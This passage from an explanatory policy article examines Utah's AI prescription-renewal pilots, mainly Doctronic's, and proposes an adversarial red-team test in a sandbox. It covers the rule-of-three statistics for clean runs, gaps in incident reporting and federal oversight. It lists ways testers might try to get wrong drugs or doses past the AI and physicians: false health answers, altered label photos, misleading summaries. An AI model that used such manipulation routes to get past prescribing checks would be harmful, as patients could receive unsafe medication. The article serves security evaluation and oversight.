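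Better reporting would help only with ordinary cases. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are supposed to publish a quarterly report comparing how often the AI disagrees with human reviewers to a measured rate at which humans disagree with each other. That comparison would make a figure like 91 percent much easier to interpret, but it could miss an attack, because two physicians who read the same false history may agree perfectly.

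### What a run of clean cases can prove

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. As with repeated attacks, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2 percent after 250 cases with no failures, and about 0.3 percent after 1,000. The signed agreement set these numbers of patients for the pilot's first two phases. To show a failure rate below 0.1 percent, Doctronic would need about 3,000 cases with no failures.

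The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample, so a test of 250 honest patients with no failures doesn't bound the failure rate for dishonest patients.

A sample of only attacks would be more relevant, but the cases would probably not be independent. Suppose 20 testers each make 50 attempts and all 1,000 fail. If each tester's attempts are variations on one idea and succeed or fail together, the sample contains only 20 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

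The formula also assumes that cases arrive at random, whereas attackers choose their methods. One success in 1,000 attempts would raise the upper bound only from 0.3 to about 0.5 percent. But if the successful method worked every time, anyone who learned it could succeed on every attempt. A good test therefore has to look for methods that work repeatedly as well as count the system's failures.

### An end-to-end test

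The test should take place in a technical sandbox, on an authorised copy of the pilot system. The copy needs the same models, system prompts, filters and fixed checks as the live version, but with invented patients, simulated Surescripts records and a dummy pharmacy. Testers could then try to get a wrong prescription without breaking the law or putting false information into anyone's medical record.

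The test copy has to match the live system, or Doctronic and Mindgard could repeat their argument about which version was tested. Doctronic's agreement already requires it to use integrity checks on its software. An outside auditor could use a similar check to confirm that the testers received the version patients use.

Mindgard could first repeat its original attacks on the copy, which would show whether Pavelle was right that the pilot rejects them. This would take perhaps a day. But defences that block known attacks often fail against adaptive ones, so the testers would also need time to learn how the system works and change their methods when an attempt fails. They should include a pharmacist or physician, since someone who knows medicine will think of more dangerous lies than a security researcher would.

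They should cover at least these kinds of attempt:

- requests for a medicine that is not on the formulary
- requests for a higher dose of a listed medicine, including when the pharmacy record is missing or out of date
- altered or misleading photographs of a label
- false or incomplete answers about symptoms, pregnancy or other medicines
- attempts to distort the summary that a physician reads

Testing with invented patients would bypass the identity check, one of the pilot's better protections, so the testers would have to examine that check separately. They would also have to examine what a person could do from a stolen account.

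The testers should record how far each attempt got. The model might write unsafe text, produce a misleading note, or approve an improper renewal. The order might then pass the fixed checks, get past the physician, and reach the dummy pharmacy. If the testers recorded only whether the order reached the pharmacy, a system that relied entirely on its physicians would look as good as one that stopped the attack without them. The difference would matter in Phase 2, when renewals can go out before a physician sees them.

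The physicians need to work under realistic conditions too. If they know that every case is an attack, they will catch more than they would in their normal work. The organisers could mix the attacks into a much larger number of harmless simulated requests and tell the physicians only that some cases are tests.

The harmless requests would also show how much the security measures hinder legitimate renewals, if the organisers report both how many proper renewals the system refused or escalated and how many improper ones it issued.

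Testing whether the system catches lies about health requires a human comparison. Actors could tell the same false stories to the AI and to ordinary telehealth physicians, then compare how often each renewed the prescription. If the physicians did no better than the AI, the failures would reflect a general weakness of remote prescribing. If they did much better, the AI would be adding risk.

A good result would not last indefinitely, because later changes to the system could weaken a defence that had worked in the test. Doctronic's proposal describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly updating its guidelines and safety settings. After each change to the model or its prompts, Doctronic could automatically rerun the attacks that had come closest to succeeding, and bring back human testers for larger changes.

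### What each result would mean

Doctronic and Mindgard could agree in advance on how to interpret the results. A reasonable version would be:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The copy rejects Mindgard's original attacks, and nobody tries new ones | Pavelle's claim about those prompts, but not a broader claim of security |
| Testers get unsafe text, but no wrong drug or dose reaches the dummy pharmacy | Pavelle's argument that unsafe text does not authorise a prescription |
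| Misleading notes persuade physicians to approve improper renewals | Mindgard's warning about notes, now for the pilot as well |
| One method repeatedly gets a wrong drug or dose to the dummy pharmacy | Mindgard's concern that its findings matter for real prescriptions |
| Only lies about health succeed, about as often as they do with human physicians | Doctronic's case on security, though not its case that a renewal needs no fresh assessment |

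If Doctronic has built its fixed checks as Pavelle describes, the most likely result is a mixture of the second and last rows, with some misleading notes. That would show Pavelle was largely right about the OxyContin example, but Utah would still have a reason to keep physicians reviewing renewals beforehand.

Just getting the pilot's chatbot to write something dangerous would prove little, because Pavelle already accepts that chatbots can do this. A test that found no improper renewals also would not show that the public chatbot is safe.

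### What Doctronic has to test and report

The "Safety and Testing Protocols" section of Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy covers physician review, clinical benchmarks and automated monitoring. The agreement does not appear to require red teaming or any other adversarial test. The closest requirement is that Doctronic regularly update its cybersecurity framework to address "emerging threats and vulnerabilities". That phrase could cover prompt-based attacks, but the specific protections listed are conventional, such as managing equipment and maintaining enough server capacity.

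This is a little surprising, because the office told MedCity News that it knew about these types of risk before the pilot began and designed the pilot's layered safeguards with them in mind.

Doctronic's monthly reports must include counts of accepted and denied requests, its agreement rates, information about complaints, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. Doctronic must also report any user complaint and any adverse health outcome from an AI renewal that it learns about. The agreement sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

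A successful attack could easily fall outside these duties. If a patient deceived the AI and came to no harm, there would be no adverse outcome, and she would be unlikely to complain. A random sample would probably miss her case too. A security researcher who found a flaw might count as a user with a complaint, but the agreement does not say so. It also contains no express duty to tell patients or the public about a vulnerability.

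Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic must submit a final report on incidents of harm, complaints and legal action. The report was due in late November 2026 unless the office extended the agreement. Outsiders may be able to obtain at least part of the report because the state's public-records law covers the office.

The office can order a test. The agreement requires Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the office prescribes, and lets the office ask for any relevant information in the monthly reports. In its April letter to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce claimed "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks. The benchmarks in the agreement do not include resistance to attack, so failing a security test would not automatically count as missing one.

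Utah's general application process comes closer to the test that is needed. Before signing an agreement, a company is supposed to give the office a demonstration or a sandbox in which officials can test and red-team the product. If the product uses generative AI, the company must also list cases from its own red teaming. The office prefers a sandbox for products that consumers use directly, because officials can work at their own pace and return to features that looked weak.

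It is unclear whether Doctronic went through this step before it signed in October 2025. Even if it did, the process has gaps. A company may have its own representative give a live demonstration instead of providing a sandbox, the page lists no pass mark, and the testing it describes takes place before deployment. Officials may also know less than a specialist firm about attacking language models.

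### Utah's other pilots

Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, has to meet a stricter standard than Doctronic. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with its AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. If the two pilots count agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of both thresholds.

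Legion's AI must also hand a patient to a human clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The summary does not mention testing whether a patient can hide these signs.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three more pilots that Utah announced on October 5, 2026. August AI, much like Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for stable adults, and it checks each request against Surescripts and screens for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness plans pelvic-floor physical therapy. Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face at five angles, and can then write a first prescription for a cream or gel.

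Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from the day the app becomes available to customers. At first, two physicians review every prescription. To move to lighter review, Nolla must meet the care pathway standard of 95 percent agreement and no missed "hard stops", cases where the AI should have refused or called a physician. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second 400.

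Only patients with a condition that should trigger a stop can test the hard-stop rule. If 10 of the first 100 patients had such a condition and the AI caught them all, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 26 percent. If a patient successfully hid a pregnancy, it would not be recorded as a miss.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Published agreement threshold | Adversarial testing after launch |
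|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew medicines on a list of nearly 200 | None in the signed agreement | None apparent in the agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | Over 98%, then over 99% | None mentioned in the state's summary |
| August AI | Renew long-term medicines for stable adults | Holland & Knight gives no figure | None mentioned by Holland & Knight |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe and renew acne creams and gels | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | Outside reviewers "stress-test system guardrails", according to the state's FAQ |

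Only the last row comes close to a requirement for adversarial testing. In the "care pathway" pilots, Nolla and Expect Fitness, independent technical auditors and academic health organisations review the AI's decision logs and "stress-test" its guardrails to verify the companies' claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes this work as part of its monitoring. The FAQ does not specify how often they do this or whether they imitate attackers. "Stress-test" could mean a determined attempt to deceive the system, or just a set of unusual but honest cases.

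The care pathway pilots also have a stricter incident rule, which requires a company to report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report pauses the AI's independent work and returns every case to human review. A repeatable attack might count as a critical system failure, although the FAQ doesn't define the term.

Utah appears to be moving towards more outside testing. Stevens (2026) reported the change in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators alongside the new pilots, and evaluators approved by the office will now vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. That vetting could include the test Doctronic's pilot lacks, but the policy as described covers new proposals, and Doctronic's proposal predates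 it.

### The federal government's position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require security measures that Utah has not, but only if Doctronic's AI falls under its authority. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. ABC News reports that the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care or decisions, and that some experts think Doctronic's AI does.

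Utah's AI office maintains that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical software and devices. As of July, the FDA had no plans to intervene, but that does not mean it has found the pilot safe or ruled that it has no authority over the pilot.

The classification also affects security. Since 2023, federal law has required companies that seek FDA authorisation for internet-connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, including a procedure for handling flaws that outsiders report. The law does not specifically mention prompt-based attacks, but such a procedure would have helped Mindgard when it tried to report its findings.

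Holland & Knight describes federal guidance on AI in clinical care as limited. Neither Doctronic's agreement nor Utah's application process cites a federal standard for testing a medical chatbot against manipulation, so Utah would have to choose its own pass mark. It could start by giving testers a fixed number of hours with a matching copy of the system and requiring that none of them can repeatedly get a prescription for the wrong drug or dose sent to the dummy pharmacy.
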